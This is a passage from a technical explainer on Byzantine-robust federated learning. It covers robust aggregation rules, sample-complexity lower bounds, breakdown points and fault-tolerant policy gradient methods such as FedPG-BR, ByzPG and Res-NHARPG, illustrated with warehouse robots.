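A single unlucky robot can make the largest honest distance very big. Jordan and colleagues therefore use a definition based on averages. If H is the set of honest agents and α bounds the Byzantine share, the rule must satisfy

E‖F − x̄_H‖² ≤ C α × (the average of E‖x_i − x_j‖² over all pairs of honest agents),

with a constant C that does not depend on the number of agents. In the ten-report example, the average squared distance between two honest reports is 0.093. The median's squared error of 0.0225 fits the definition if C is at least 0.8, and MDA's error with the false reports at 0.7 fits if C is at least 1.6.

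The factor α makes this definition demanding because the rule must return the exact average when α is zero. Neither the median nor the geometric median meets this requirement, and Jordan and colleagues fix the geometric median with a step called bucketing. The server randomly divides the reports into small buckets, averages each bucket, and applies the rule to the bucket averages. With two Byzantine robots among ten, each bucket holds two reports, so at least three of the five averages are free of false reports. As α shrinks, the buckets get bigger and the result moves towards a plain average.

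*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) measures disagreement among the honest reports by their variance, the average squared distance from their mean. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if its squared error is at most κ times that variance, again for every group of K − f reports. This change removes the dimension factor from the coordinate-wise rules, because squared errors and variances both add up across the entries of a vector. Much of the apparent weakness of the median and the trimmed mean with many parameters therefore came from measuring the honest reports' spread by its largest distance.

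Allouah and colleagues also proposed nearest-neighbour mixing, a way to improve almost any rule. Before applying the rule, the server replaces each report with the average of the K − f reports closest to it, counting the report itself. With the false reports at −2.5, each honest robot's seven nearest reports are the seven honest ones, so all seven become 1.0 and the median rises from 0.85 to exactly 1.0. With the false reports at 0.7, mixing doesn't help, and the median falls to 0.79. The theorem guarantees a better worst case, but mixing can still give a worse result on particular numbers.

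Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly sharpened these guarantees, and the basic rules are still used. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) lists values of κ with all their constants. For ten robots, three of them Byzantine, κ is 7.9 for the trimmed mean, 10.5 for Krum and 12.3 for the geometric median. No rule can have a κ below f/(K − 2f), which is 0.75 here. In the ten-report example, the squared error of these three rules never exceeded the variance of the honest reports.

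Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) studied that gap between proof and practice in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They defined κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule's guarantee holds, and showed that earlier bounds thought to be tight were not. They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which averages several reports with the lowest Krum scores instead of taking only the best one, is robust. Engineers had long preferred MultiKrum because it did better in tests. For the fleet of ten, the new bounds place κ* between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum, and between 3 and 7.8 for a MultiKrum that averages seven reports. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule is safer for ten robots. With three Byzantine robots in a hundred, the upper bounds are 6.0 for Krum and 1.6 for MultiKrum, which favors averaging more clearly.

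Another refinement measures the variance of the honest reports only in the direction where they vary most. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) uses this measure, which is the largest eigenvalue of the honest reports' covariance matrix. If the noise is spread evenly over d parameters, the total variance is d times this eigenvalue, so a bound based on the eigenvalue can be far tighter. A rule called SMEA achieves the best possible order of error by this measure, but like MDA, it has to search through groups of reports, which limits it to small fleets.

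### Why less noise leaves an attacker less room

All these definitions limit the error to a factor that depends on the rule, multiplied by how much the honest robots disagree. The server cannot reduce this factor below the lower limits f/(K − f) and f/(K − 2f). When the robots all learn the same task, their disagreement is pure noise, which they can reduce themselves with no such limit. Halving the noise also halves the largest error that a hidden false report can cause.

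The most direct method is for each robot to make more runs before reporting. At the fork in the warehouse, nine robots reported 0 and one reported 10, when the true gradient was 1. All six rules would return 0, with or without an attacker. If each robot instead averages 100 runs before it reports, the standard deviation of a report drops from 3 to 0.3, and most reports fall between 0.7 and 1.3, much like the honest reports in the example. The same rules then return a value near 1. With 10,000 runs each, the standard deviation would be 0.03.

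The guarantee that Jordan and colleagues proved for their centralised policy gradient method shows how batch size compares with fleet size. After many rounds, the squared length of the gradient is on average at most a constant times

(σ²/N) × (α + 1/K),

where σ² bounds the variance of a gradient estimate from one trajectory and N is the number of trajectories in each agent's batch. With ten agents and α = 0.3, the bracket equals 0.4. A fleet of a thousand with the same Byzantine share brings it down only to 0.301, because adding agents does nothing about α. Doubling N halves the whole expression. Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised learning, where the error due to Byzantine machines is of order α/√n if each machine holds n data points.

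Larger batches cost time in every round. Momentum is a cheaper way to average, since it reuses old gradients. Each honest agent keeps a running average and sends that to the server in place of its latest gradient:

m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) g_t.

Here g_t is the new gradient estimate, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weight on old estimates decays. If the policy did not change, β = 0.9 would eventually reduce the standard deviation of an agent's noise to about 23% of its original value, and β = 0.99 to about 7%. This requires no extra trajectories.

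But the policy keeps changing, so the old gradients in the average belong to earlier policies. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that raising β brings the honest agents' reports closer together but moves their average further from the current gradient. They therefore take smaller steps as β approaches 1, so that the policy changes little over the period the average covers. With the right balance between β and step size, training for long enough makes the error as small as desired for any f below K/2.

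The experiments used image classification, with five Byzantine workers among 15 or 25. With momentum (β = 0.99), the six robust rules were nearly as accurate under all four attacks as a run without attacks. Without momentum, some attacks still did serious damage, especially one designed to hide within the noise in honest workers' gradients. Momentum alone was not enough, since on one dataset a rule that did not meet the definition of resilient averaging did equally badly with and without momentum. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where old gradients may go out of date faster because each change of policy also changes the data.

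Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that robust rules alone can leave an error of order κσ², however long training lasts, if honest workers send fresh gradients from batches of fixed size. Their lower bound shows that a better analysis can't remove this part of the error. It disappears over time when the workers send momentum instead.

Momentum also makes it more important to protect an agent's stored state from attackers. With β = 0.99, half of any error an attacker added to a robot's running average would remain 69 rounds after the attacker stopped controlling the robot.

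Noise reduction also can't remove real differences between honest reports. If one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly the elderly, their true gradients differ no matter how many records each one averages. Ruan and colleagues proved that the resulting error remains with or without momentum. *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks* (2025) brings honest reports closer together by giving several devices overlapping data, which improved the results of four robust rules on a regression task. Hospitals that aren't allowed to share patient records can't use this method.

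## How large a share of corrupted agents can be tolerated, and at what cost?

With a trusted server, a federation can learn as long as fewer than half of its agents are Byzantine, and no aggregation rule can raise that limit. Even below the limit, corrupted agents increase the number of samples the honest ones need to reach the same accuracy. The limit falls and the honest agents need even more samples if they observe different parts of the task or work in different environments.

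### Why one half is the limit

Suppose that five of ten robots are Byzantine and that the server receives five reports of 1 and five of −1. The true gradient may be 1, in which case the robots that reported −1 are lying, or it may be −1, in which case the others are. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is wrong by 1 in both cases, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 1 in one of them. Reports of 1,000 and −1,000 would make the error a thousand times larger, so no rule can guarantee a bounded error.

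Collecting more data doesn't reveal which robots are honest. The Byzantine robots can follow the algorithm faithfully in an imaginary warehouse where the gradient is −1, so their reports look as plausible as the honest ones.

With four Byzantine robots out of ten, the tie disappears. Any two groups of six that could be the honest group share at least two robots, so two explanations of the same reports must partly agree. If honest reports contained no noise, only one value could be reported by six robots. In general, with f Byzantine agents among K, two possible honest groups share at least K − 2f agents, and this minimum overlap reaches zero when f = K/2. Ganesh and colleagues accordingly give one half as the best possible breakdown point, the share of Byzantine agents at which guarantees fail.

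The argument assumes that the server has no information beyond the reports. A server with its own copy of the warehouse could learn without the fleet, but it would then gain nothing from the federation.

The limit is still higher than for the Byzantine generals, who have no trusted server. A hundred generals can tolerate at most 33 traitors, while a server with a hundred robots can tolerate 49 Byzantine ones.

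### The cost in samples

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* gives a lower bound on the cost for a general learning problem in which K machines each draw T noisy samples. To get within ε of the best possible result with probability at least 2/3, any algorithm needs

T ≥ c × (1/ε²) × (1/K + f²/K²)

samples per machine, where c is a constant that depends on the noise and the size of the search region. The term 1/K is the ordinary cost of averaging out noise, and it shrinks as the federation grows. The term f²/K², which equals α², is the extra cost of the Byzantine machines. It depends only on their share.

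The proof uses a task in which the learner adjusts one parameter within a fixed range, and the objective is a straight line that slopes gently up or down. To get within ε of the best result, the learner only has to find out which way the line slopes.

Suppose a hundred robots are estimating a slope that is either 0.01 or −0.01, and an estimate from one run has a standard deviation of 1. Each robot averages 100 runs, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.1. About 54% of honest robots will then report a positive number if the slope is positive, and about 46% will if it is negative. The bell curves of honest reports in the two cases share 92% of their area. About seven Byzantine robots in the hundred can make the two cases look identical by filling in the remaining 8% with reports that would be more common in the other case.

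With 10,000 runs per robot, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the curves share only 32% of their area. About 41 in every 100 robots must now be Byzantine to hide the slope. As the number of runs grows further, the share needed approaches one half, where the argument about the tie applies.

When the slope ε is small compared with the noise, the share of Byzantine robots needed to hide it is roughly ε√T. The server can therefore tolerate a share α only if ε√T is larger than about α. This means T must be larger than about α²/ε², which is the second term of the bound.

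For convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, the same paper describes an algorithm that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors and a usually smaller term of order 1/ε. The extra α²/ε² is therefore unavoidable for these problems. If the objective is also strongly curved around its optimum, both terms of the bound scale with 1/ε instead of 1/ε², but their ratio stays the same.

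The lower bound is less certain for policy gradients. Ganesh and colleagues point out that the linear objectives in the proof may not satisfy their assumptions about policies. They believe the bound still holds but do not prove it. Their policy gradient method needs a number of trajectories of the same order as the bound, up to logarithmic factors, when the server uses minimum-diameter averaging, the trimmed mean or mean around the median. If the lower bound holds, these three rules are close to the best possible in K, f and ε.

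### What a hundred agents are worth

The bound can be rewritten as (1/ε²) × (1/K)(1 + f²/K). A federation of n honest agents would need about (1/ε²) × (1/n) samples per agent, so the corrupted federation learns about as fast as K/(1 + f²/K) honest agents. The table gives this number for K = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Byzantine agents f | (1/K)(1 + f²/K) | Learns about as fast as |
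|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 honest agents |
| 10 | 0.02 | 50 honest agents |
| 30 | 0.10 | 10 honest agents |
| 49 | 0.25 | 4 honest agents |

When 30 of 100 agents are corrupted (f = 30), a server that knew which 70 were honest could learn about as fast as a federation of 70 honest agents. Most of the slowdown therefore comes from not knowing which agents are honest.

The last two rows need some caution because the lower bound formally covers only Byzantine shares below 10%, and constants matter a good deal near one half. In the example of the two slopes, if each robot is Byzantine with probability 0.3, the Byzantine robots can hide a slope of about 0.57 times the standard deviation of one honest robot's average. An average over three honest robots has about that much noise, so the federation is worth about three agents by this measure, compared with ten in the table. At a probability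 of 0.49, the Byzantine robots can hide a slope of about twice the standard deviation of one honest robot's average, so an honest robot would do better to leave the federation and learn alone.

The two terms in the bound are equal when f = √K. Below this threshold, ordinary noise accounts for most of the bound, and the federation keeps nearly all of its linear speed-up. Above it, the corruption term is larger. The threshold is 10 corrupted agents in a federation of 100 and 100 in a federation of 10,000, so it falls from 10% of the agents to 1%.

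However many agents join, a federation with a fixed Byzantine share α never learns faster than about 1/α² honest agents would. This ceiling is 10,000 honest agents when 1% of the federation is Byzantine, 100 when 10% is, and 11 when 30% is. If the number of Byzantine agents grows more slowly than the federation, adding agents continues to help. Ganesh and colleagues calculate that when the number of Byzantine agents in a federation of K agents is of order K^δ, for δ between one half and 1, the speed-up is of order K^(2(1−δ)). With 10,000 agents, of which 1,000 are Byzantine, δ is 0.75 and the speed-up is about 100.

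A company can speed up learning more by checking who joins than by recruiting more agents. When 10% of agents are corrupted, going from 1,000 agents to 10,000 lowers the factor only from 0.011 to 0.0101. Halving the corrupted share to 5% in the federation of 1,000 lowers it to 0.0035.

### The cost when agents learn values

In October 2026, Maity and Mitra proved the first lower bound of this kind for federated reinforcement learning itself. It concerns agents that estimate the optimal action values Q*. After T samples per agent, any method can be left with an error of order

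α / ((1 − γ)√T),

multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. For any method, they show, there is a task on which the error is at least this large with probability one quarter or more.

The construction has one state and one action, which always leads back to that state. Only the reward is random, with an unknown mean μ. The action's value is the mean reward plus the discounted value of returning to the state, so Q* = μ + γQ*, which gives Q* = μ/(1 − γ). Any error in the estimated mean is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) in the estimated value, a factor of 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

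In the proof, each agent is Byzantine with probability α, independently of the others. The Byzantine agents can choose their reports to cancel the difference between the bell curves of two tasks with slightly different mean rewards, so both tasks produce exactly the same distribution of reports. The server then can't tell the tasks apart, even though it sees every individual reward, which is more than federated learning normally allows. This part of the error would therefore be unavoidable even if agents shared their trajectories.

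If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, γ is 0.9 and a tenth of the agents are Byzantine, the unavoidable error after 10,000 samples per agent is about 0.1/(0.1 × 100) = 0.01. Adding agents does not reduce this error, but quadrupling the samples per agent would halve it. The number of samples each agent needs to reach an error ε is again α²/ε², apart from the factor for γ.

The main limitation Maity and Mitra state is that this bound does not account for how often agents visit each state-action pair. Every sample in the one-state task is informative, whereas a robot in a warehouse may reach the far corner only once in a thousand steps. They conjecture in the main text that the bound should depend on visit frequency, and they prove a version that does in an appendix. They add a second action whose reward is the same in both tasks, so only a share p of each agent's samples helps distinguish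 the tasks. The unavoidable error is then of order α/((1 − γ)√(pT)). If agents try the informative action 1% of the time, this error is ten times as large as when every sample is informative.

Each agent here is Byzantine with probability α, so only the expected number of Byzantine agents is fixed. With a hundred agents and α = 0.1, the actual number will often be 7 or 13. The usual model instead sets a fixed maximum f, although the difference matters little in a large federation. The lower bound uses a task with one state, which requires no planning, so corruption could have a larger effect in larger tasks.

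The best known methods nearly match the lower bound in their dependence on α and T. Maity and Mitra's earlier algorithm had an error of order √α/√T, and their October algorithm reduces this to α/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The gap is still large when γ is close to 1, because the newer algorithm's error guarantee grows with 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2) and the lower bound only with 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the first factor is a thousand times the second, and it isn't known how much of that difference is necessary.

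### An honest majority for every state and action

An honest majority across the whole federation may not be enough when agents visit different places. Suppose only four of the ten robots ever enter the cold store, and all three Byzantine robots are among them. Seven of the ten robots are honest, but three of the four reports about the cold store are false, and the six robots that never go there can't correct them.

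Maity and Mitra therefore require an honest majority among the agents that can observe each state-action pair, so at most a share α < 1/2 of those agents may be Byzantine. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because if every agent that visits a pair is Byzantine, the server has no honest information about it.

This can make a large federation fragile. If only ten of a thousand robots visit some aisle, an attacker who controls five of those ten, or 0.5% of the fleet, can defeat any aggregation rule for that aisle. The usual speed-up from sharing data is also limited. In Maity and Mitra's guarantee, the worst error over all state-action pairs depends on the smallest number of agents that observe any pair, so the thousand robots may learn about that aisle no faster than ten would.

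The damage can also spread beyond the aisle, because an action's value includes the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If γ = 0.9, a false value of 100 in the cold store can add as much as 90 to the value of a step that leads there, and as much as 81 to the step before that. A robot that never enters the cold store in training could still learn to drive towards it.

Maity and Mitra's algorithm takes as given which agents observe which pairs. A company can often supply this information from its floor plans and work schedules. If the robots reported it themselves, Byzantine robots could claim to have visited every rarely used aisle and become the majority there.

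The problem is milder for policy gradients when the warehouses are identical, because all the honest robots run the policy that the server broadcasts, so on average each robot visits a given place as often as the others do. In a given round, only one robot may still happen to encounter a rare event, as when a single robot found the parcel at the fork.

### Honest agents in different environments

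So far every honest agent has faced the same task. But if three of the ten warehouses have wet floors, robots there learn that driving slowly earns more reward, and they report a negative gradient for the speed parameter while the others report a positive one. All ten reports are accurate, but the server would receive the same ones if three Byzantine robots were trying to slow down the fleet. If it discards the three reports, it learns a policy that may be dangerous on wet floors. If it accepts them, Byzantine robots can slow down the fleet by imitating robots on wet floors. Larger batches and momentum do little to help, because they reduce noise and this disagreement comes from a real difference between warehouses.

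Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how such differences affect the limits in supervised learning, where each agent has its own data and its own loss to minimise. They describe the differences by two numbers, G and B. If g_i is honest agent i's true gradient and ḡ is the average of the honest gradients, then for every setting of the parameters

the average of ‖g_i − ḡ‖² over honest agents ≤ G² + B²‖ḡ‖².

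G measures the disagreement that remains at the best compromise, where the average gradient ḡ is zero. B measures how much the disagreement can grow as the parameters move away from that point. With G = 0 and B = 1, the typical disagreement can be as large as the average gradient.

They proved that the breakdown point is then 1/(2 + B²). It is one half if B = 0, one third if B = 1 and one sixth if B = 2. Even below this point, some error remains that no algorithm can remove:

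error ≥ (G²/8μ) × f / (K − (2 + B²)f),

where μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average loss. The number of samples does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data never brings the error below this floor. The table gives the last factor for a hundred agents.

| Byzantine agents among 100 | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.97 | 33 |
| 40 | 2 | No bounded error |
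| 49 | 24.5 | No bounded error |

The robot example shows why the breakdown point falls below one half. Suppose three of the ten robots report that a high speed is best, three report that a low speed is best, and speed makes almost no difference to the other four. Either group of three could be Byzantine. Four of the seven honest robots provide almost no evidence about speed, so the server effectively faces a three-against-three tie. If those four are completely indifferent, B² is 4/3, and the formula gives a breakdown point of exactly three in ten. The proof by Allouah and colleagues uses the same arrangement, with a middle group whose losses are so flat that the two possible optima can lie arbitrarily far apart.

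B is hard to estimate in practice. For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that B² is at most 2L/μ − 1, where L is the largest curvature of any honest agent's loss. If L is ten times μ, B² could be as high as 19, and tolerance would then be guaranteed only when fewer than 5% of agents are Byzantine. But this bound can be very pessimistic, since it is at least 1 even for identical agents, whose true B is zero.

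In a regression task with seven honest and three Byzantine workers, they gave each honest worker a single, different data point to make the differences between them extreme. Nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean still learned well under four kinds of attack. Earlier theory could not explain this because it assumed B = 0, which even simple regression can violate. In other tests, learning broke down at Byzantine shares well below one half, as the new theory predicts.

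The exact formulas may not carry over to reinforcement learning, because the lower bound is for strongly convex losses and expected return rarely has such a simple shape. The three-against-three tie does not depend on that shape, so a similar problem should arise whenever honest agents have different tasks. Reinforcement learning also adds a difference between agents, since the same policy can lead robots in different warehouses to different states.

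The main guarantees for federated reinforcement learning, from Fan and colleagues, Ganesh and colleagues, and Maity and Mitra, assume that every agent has the same Markov decision process. The last two papers list differing agents or environments as future work. Ten warehouses built to one plan may come close enough to this assumption. For hospitals with different patients, one half is only an upper limit on the share of corrupted agents that can be tolerated. The real limit depends on how much the honest hospitals differ, and the server can't measure that from the hospitals' reports without first knowing which hospitals are honest.

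## How do fault-tolerant policy gradient methods work?

Most of the aggregation rules described so far come from supervised learning, where each machine holds a fixed set of examples. Reinforcement learning adds three difficulties, which Fan and colleagues described in 2021 when they introduced FedPG-BR (federated policy gradient with Byzantine resilience).

In reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy changes, so methods that reuse old gradients to save effort must correct for this change to work.

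The objective J(θ) is also non-concave, so it can have several peaks. If a robot has learned a long route around a shelf, every small change to the route may slow it down, even though a much shorter route exists. Fan and colleagues therefore aim only for a stationary point, a policy at which the squared length of the gradient is at most ε on average.

Gradient estimates are very noisy, which makes false reports harder to detect. FedPG-BR and two methods from 2024, ByzPG and Res-NHARPG, all reuse earlier gradients to reduce this noise and combine the agents' reports in a way that limits the influence of false ones. They differ in what they assume about the noise and in how much work the server does.

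### Importance weights

Suppose the server wants the gradient at an old policy θ₀, but its latest runs come from a newer policy θ. It can still use them if it multiplies the estimate from each run τ by an importance weight,

ω(τ) = p(τ|θ₀) / p(τ|θ),

which is how much more probable the run was under the old policy than under the new one. As with REINFORCE, the server doesn't need to know how the warehouse behaves, because the transition probabilities cancel and leave only the probabilities of the robot's own actions.

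In the earlier fork example, a left turn earns 1 and the true gradient is always 1. Under an old policy that turns left half the time, a left turn gives an estimate of 2 and a right turn gives 0. If the new policy turns left 80% of the time, averaging these estimates over the new runs gives 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is too high because left turns are now more common. Weighting each left turn by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 corrects the average to 0.8 × 0.625 × 2 = 1.

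The weights can become very large in long tasks because each one is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If every action in a run of 500 steps was 1% more probable under the old policy, the weight of that run is 1.01^500, or about 145. A few such runs can dominate the estimate. Fan and colleagues assume that the variance of the weights never exceeds a constant W, but Ganesh and colleagues object that nobody can verify this in practice.

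### One round of FedPG-BR

FedPG-BR alternates between large batches of runs at the agents and small batches at the server. One round goes as follows:

1. The server broadcasts its current policy θ₀.
2. Each honest agent makes B runs with that policy and sends the average of its gradient estimates. Byzantine agents send whatever they like.
3. The server filters the reports and averages the ones it keeps. The result, μ, is its estimate of the gradient at θ₀.
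4. The server then improves the policy in a series of small steps. Before each step it makes b runs with its current policy θ in its own copy of the environment, where b is much smaller than B. It then moves θ in the direction

v = μ + the average over the b runs of [ g(τ|θ) − ω(τ) g(τ|θ₀) ].

The bracket estimates how much the gradient has changed since the server moved away from θ₀. Both of its terms come from the same run, so much of their noise cancels while the two policies are close. At the fork, all of it cancels. If the current policy turns left with probability p, both terms are 1/p after a left turn and 0 after a right turn. The bracket is therefore zero on every run, which is correct because the gradient is 1 under both policies. A fresh estimate from one run would have been either 1/p or 0.

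This technique is called stochastic variance-reduced gradient. Without it, the server would need another large batch from the agents before every step. The version in FedPG-BR draws the number of small steps at random, with an average of B/b, which simplifies the proof. The server therefore makes about B runs per round, as many as each agent, so the method is suitable only where the server can run the policy in an environment.

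### The filter

The filter relies on the strong assumption that a gradient estimate from a single run is never more than σ from the true gradient. An average of B such estimates is then also within σ of it, so any two honest reports are at most 2σ apart.

Honest reports are usually much closer together. Fan and colleagues use a concentration inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value, to show that all the honest reports lie within σ√(V/B) of the true gradient with probability at least 1 − δ. Here V = 2 log(2K/δ). Two honest reports are then at most 2σ√(V/B) apart. For ten agents with B = 64, the largest δ their convergence theorem allows is 1/3200, which makes V about 22.1 and this maximum distance about 1.18σ.

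The server uses this distance first:

1. It lists as candidates all reports that lie within 1.18σ of more than half of the reports.
2. It averages the candidates and finds the candidate closest to that average.
3. It keeps every report within 1.18σ of this central candidate.
4. If it has kept fewer than (1 − α)K reports, which is seven when three of ten robots may be Byzantine, it starts again with the distance 2σ.

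The filter does well on the ten reports used earlier to compare aggregation rules, where seven honest robots report between 0.7 and 1.3. With a distance of 0.6, the filter drops the three false reports when they are at −2.5 and returns exactly 1.0. When they are at 0.7, it keeps all ten reports and returns 0.91, which is closer to the truth than any of the six rules came. If the false reports are all equal and below the honest ones, they do the most damage at 0.3, where the filter returns 0.79. But the server has to choose the distance in advance, which the six rules don't require.

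The argument for the filter is easiest to follow with the distance 2σ. Honest robots are in the majority and their reports are all within 2σ of one another, so every honest report is a candidate. A false report can also be a candidate, but only if it is within 2σ of more than half of all reports. At least one of those reports is honest, so the false report is within 3σ of the true gradient. Fan and colleagues then calculate that the candidates' average is less than 2σ from the true gradient, and conclude that the candidate closest to this average is within σ of the true gradient. If so, every honest report is within 2σ of the centre and is kept, and any false report the server accepts is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

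The last conclusion doesn't quite follow. The proof covers only the case in which the Byzantine agents all send the same report, but they may send different ones. Suppose the true gradient is 0 and σ is 1, six honest robots report 1, the seventh reports −1, and the Byzantine robots report 3, 3 and 1.22. All ten reports are candidates and their average is 1.22, so the false report of 1.22 becomes the centre. The server then keeps both reports of 3 and drops the honest −1, which is 2.22 from the centre.

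The centre is always a candidate, so it is within 3σ of the true gradient, and no accepted report can be more than 5σ from the true gradient. Part of the proof comes from a supervised method that keeps reports within 4σ of the centre, which includes every honest report but can admit false ones up to 7σ from the true gradient. In both cases, the constants in the guarantee get worse, but how it depends on K and α should not change.

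### What FedPG-BR guarantees

After T rounds, the expected squared length of the gradient, at a policy picked at random from those rounds, is at most

2Ψ(J* − J₀) / (T B^(1/3)) + 8σ² / ((1 − α)² K B) + 96 α² σ² V / ((1 − α)² B).

Here J* is the best possible return, J₀ is the return of the starting policy, and Ψ is a constant that depends mainly on how smooth J is. The first term shrinks as training continues. The second is ordinary noise, which falls as more agents join. The third is the effect of the Byzantine agents, and only a larger batch or a smaller α reduces it. In a later version of the paper, Fan and colleagues corrected the proof, and the correction multiplies the whole bound by 4.

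The constants are large. With ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and B = 64, the corrected third term is about 24σ², which is too large for the bound to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01σ² would take about 270,000 runs per agent in every round. The theorem is mainly useful for showing how the required number of runs grows.

To make the bound equal to ε, T has to be about 1/(εB^(1/3)) because of the first term, and B has to be about (1/K + α²)/ε because of the other two. Each agent makes T × B runs in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, this comes to

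(1/ε^(5/3)) × (1/K^(2/3) + α^(4/3)).

A single honest agent needs about 1/ε^(5/3) runs, compared with 1/ε² for a plain policy gradient method. For ε = 0.001, that is about 100,000 runs instead of a million.

With ten agents and α = 0.3, the second bracket is 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42, so each agent needs about 42% of the runs it would need alone. Adding agents reduces only the first term, so with the same Byzantine share the factor is 0.21 for a thousand agents and never falls below 0.20. Without any Byzantine agents, ten agents learn about 4.6 times as fast as one, so the speed-up is still less than linear.

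### Bounded noise and bounded variance

Jordan and colleagues, including Fan, later relaxed the assumption that every estimate is within σ of the true gradient. Their method, ByzPG, requires only that the average squared distance is at most σ². Policy gradient research without Byzantine agents usually makes this weaker assumption, so their results are easier to compare with the rest of the field.

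In the fork example, the largest error can be much larger than the standard deviation. When the robot turns left one time in ten, its estimates of 0 and 10 have a standard deviation of 3, but the largest error is 9. When it turns left one time in a hundred, the standard deviation is about 10 and the largest error is 99. Successes are often rare in reinforcement learning, and this rarity increases the largest error much more than the standard deviation.

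FedPG-BR requires a value for σ, and a low value can exclude honest reports while a high one can admit false ones. Suppose nine robots report 0 and one reports 10 after a single run each, and the server uses the fallback distance 2σ. With σ = 3, the server drops the 10 and learns nothing from the remaining zeros. With σ = 9, it keeps all ten reports and gets the correct average, 1, but it would also have accepted a false report of 15.

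In principle, the stronger assumption adds little to what all these methods already assume. If rewards, run length and the gradient of an action's log-probability are bounded, so is the gradient estimate. But this bound can be too large to be useful. If G and R are the bounds on the log-probability gradient and the reward, the norm of the estimate can reach HGR/(1 − γ) without a baseline. With the settings that Fan and colleagues used for the half-cheetah task, H = 500 and γ = 0.995, that is 100,000 × GR, and a filter this wide would stop almost nothing. They instead let the server estimate σ and used 0.9 for this task, so an unusual honest run could exceed it.

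### ByzPG

ByzPG replaces the separate inner loop with a coin toss. In each round, the server does one of two things:

- With probability p, and always in the first round, it asks every agent for a gradient estimate from a large batch of B runs. It combines the reports with a robust aggregation rule, which needs no value for σ.
- Otherwise it leaves the agents alone, makes b runs itself, and updates its previous estimate: v_t = v_(t−1) + the average over the b runs of [ g(τ|θ_t) − ω(τ) g(τ|θ_(t−1)) ].

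This is the same correction as in FedPG-BR, except that it starts from the previous policy instead of the one at the start of the round. Jordan and colleagues set p = 1/B in their analysis, so with batches of 100, the agents take part in about one round in a hundred. This gives Byzantine agents few chances to interfere, but an undetected error stays in the server's estimate until the next large batch replaces it.

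A similar method for supervised learning has the agents compute the small batches too. Jordan and colleagues found in their analysis that a robust rule introduces some bias every time the server uses it, and that in the small-batch rounds this bias outweighs the reduction in noise. They say that having the server compute the small batches itself was key to matching the sample complexity of methods without fault tolerance.

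The guarantee needs some conversion before comparison. Jordan and colleagues write ε² for the squared length of the gradient, where Fan and colleagues write ε. In the notation of Fan and colleagues, each ByzPG agent needs about

(1/ε^(3/2)) × (1/K + √(α/K))

runs. With ten agents and α = 0.3 the second bracket is 0.27, and with a thousand agents it is 0.018. Unlike in FedPG-BR, the cost per agent keeps falling as the federation grows, even if the Byzantine share stays the same. When α = 0, the speed-up is linear.

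This improvement has a limit. The formula describes what happens as ε shrinks for a federation of fixed size. For a given ε, every agent still has to complete the large batch in the first round, which the theorem requires to be of order (α + 1/K)/ε. Each agent therefore needs at least about α/ε runs, however many agents join.

### Res-NHARPG

FedPG-BR and ByzPG both rely on importance weights and on runs at the server. Ganesh and colleagues also object to the server runs, because federated learning doesn't generally allow the server to hold its own data, which could leak private information. Whether this matters depends on the application. A company can build a test warehouse where its server can collect data, but a server that coordinates hospitals has no patients to collect data from.

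Their method, Res-NHARPG (resilient normalized Hessian-aided recursive policy gradient), avoids both. Each agent makes two runs per round and keeps a running average of its gradient estimates, much like the momentum described earlier:

d_t = (1 − η_t)(d_(t−1) + v_t) + η_t g(τ_t|θ_t).

The new part, v_t, corrects the old average for the latest change of policy. Suppose the true gradient for some parameter is 1.0, and falls to 0.8 when the server raises the parameter by 0.2. Ordinary momentum would still include the outdated 1.0 in its average. If the agent knows that the gradient falls by 1 for each unit increase in the parameter, it can correct its old average by subtracting 1 × 0.2 before averaging in the new gradient.

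With many parameters, these rates of change form a matrix called the Hessian. The agent picks a random point on the straight line between the previous policy and the current one, makes a run with the policy at that point, and uses the run to estimate the Hessian there. Because the point is random, the correction is right on average even if the Hessian varies along the line. The agent needs only the product of the Hessian with the change in θ, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. It never has to construct the full matrix, which would have 25 million entries for a policy with 5,000 parameters.

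Ganesh and colleagues set η_t = 1/t, which weights the estimates from all rounds equally. The noise in an honest report then falls roughly as 1/√t without large batches, so after 100 rounds it is about a tenth of its initial level. The amount by which attackers can distort their reports without being detected shrinks at the same rate.

The server combines the reports with one of the six robust rules and then takes a normalised step. The step's length follows a fixed schedule, so the combined report affects only its direction. This stops attackers from causing an oversized step, but it makes a robust rule essential. In the earlier example of three robots that reverse and enlarge their gradients, the plain average is −0.05g. A normalised method using that average would take a full step backwards, while an ordinary method would barely move.

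### A guarantee about the best policy

Ganesh and colleagues also prove a stronger guarantee than the others, one that bounds the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return J*. FedPG-BR and ByzPG can stop at any stationary point, even one with a poor return.

The stronger result depends on an assumption called Fisher non-degeneracy. The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The assumption is that they respond at some minimum rate μ_F, whatever the current policy and whichever direction the parameters move in. It follows that

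J* − J(θ) ≤ (G/μ_F) × ‖∇J(θ)‖ + √ε_bias / (1 − γ),

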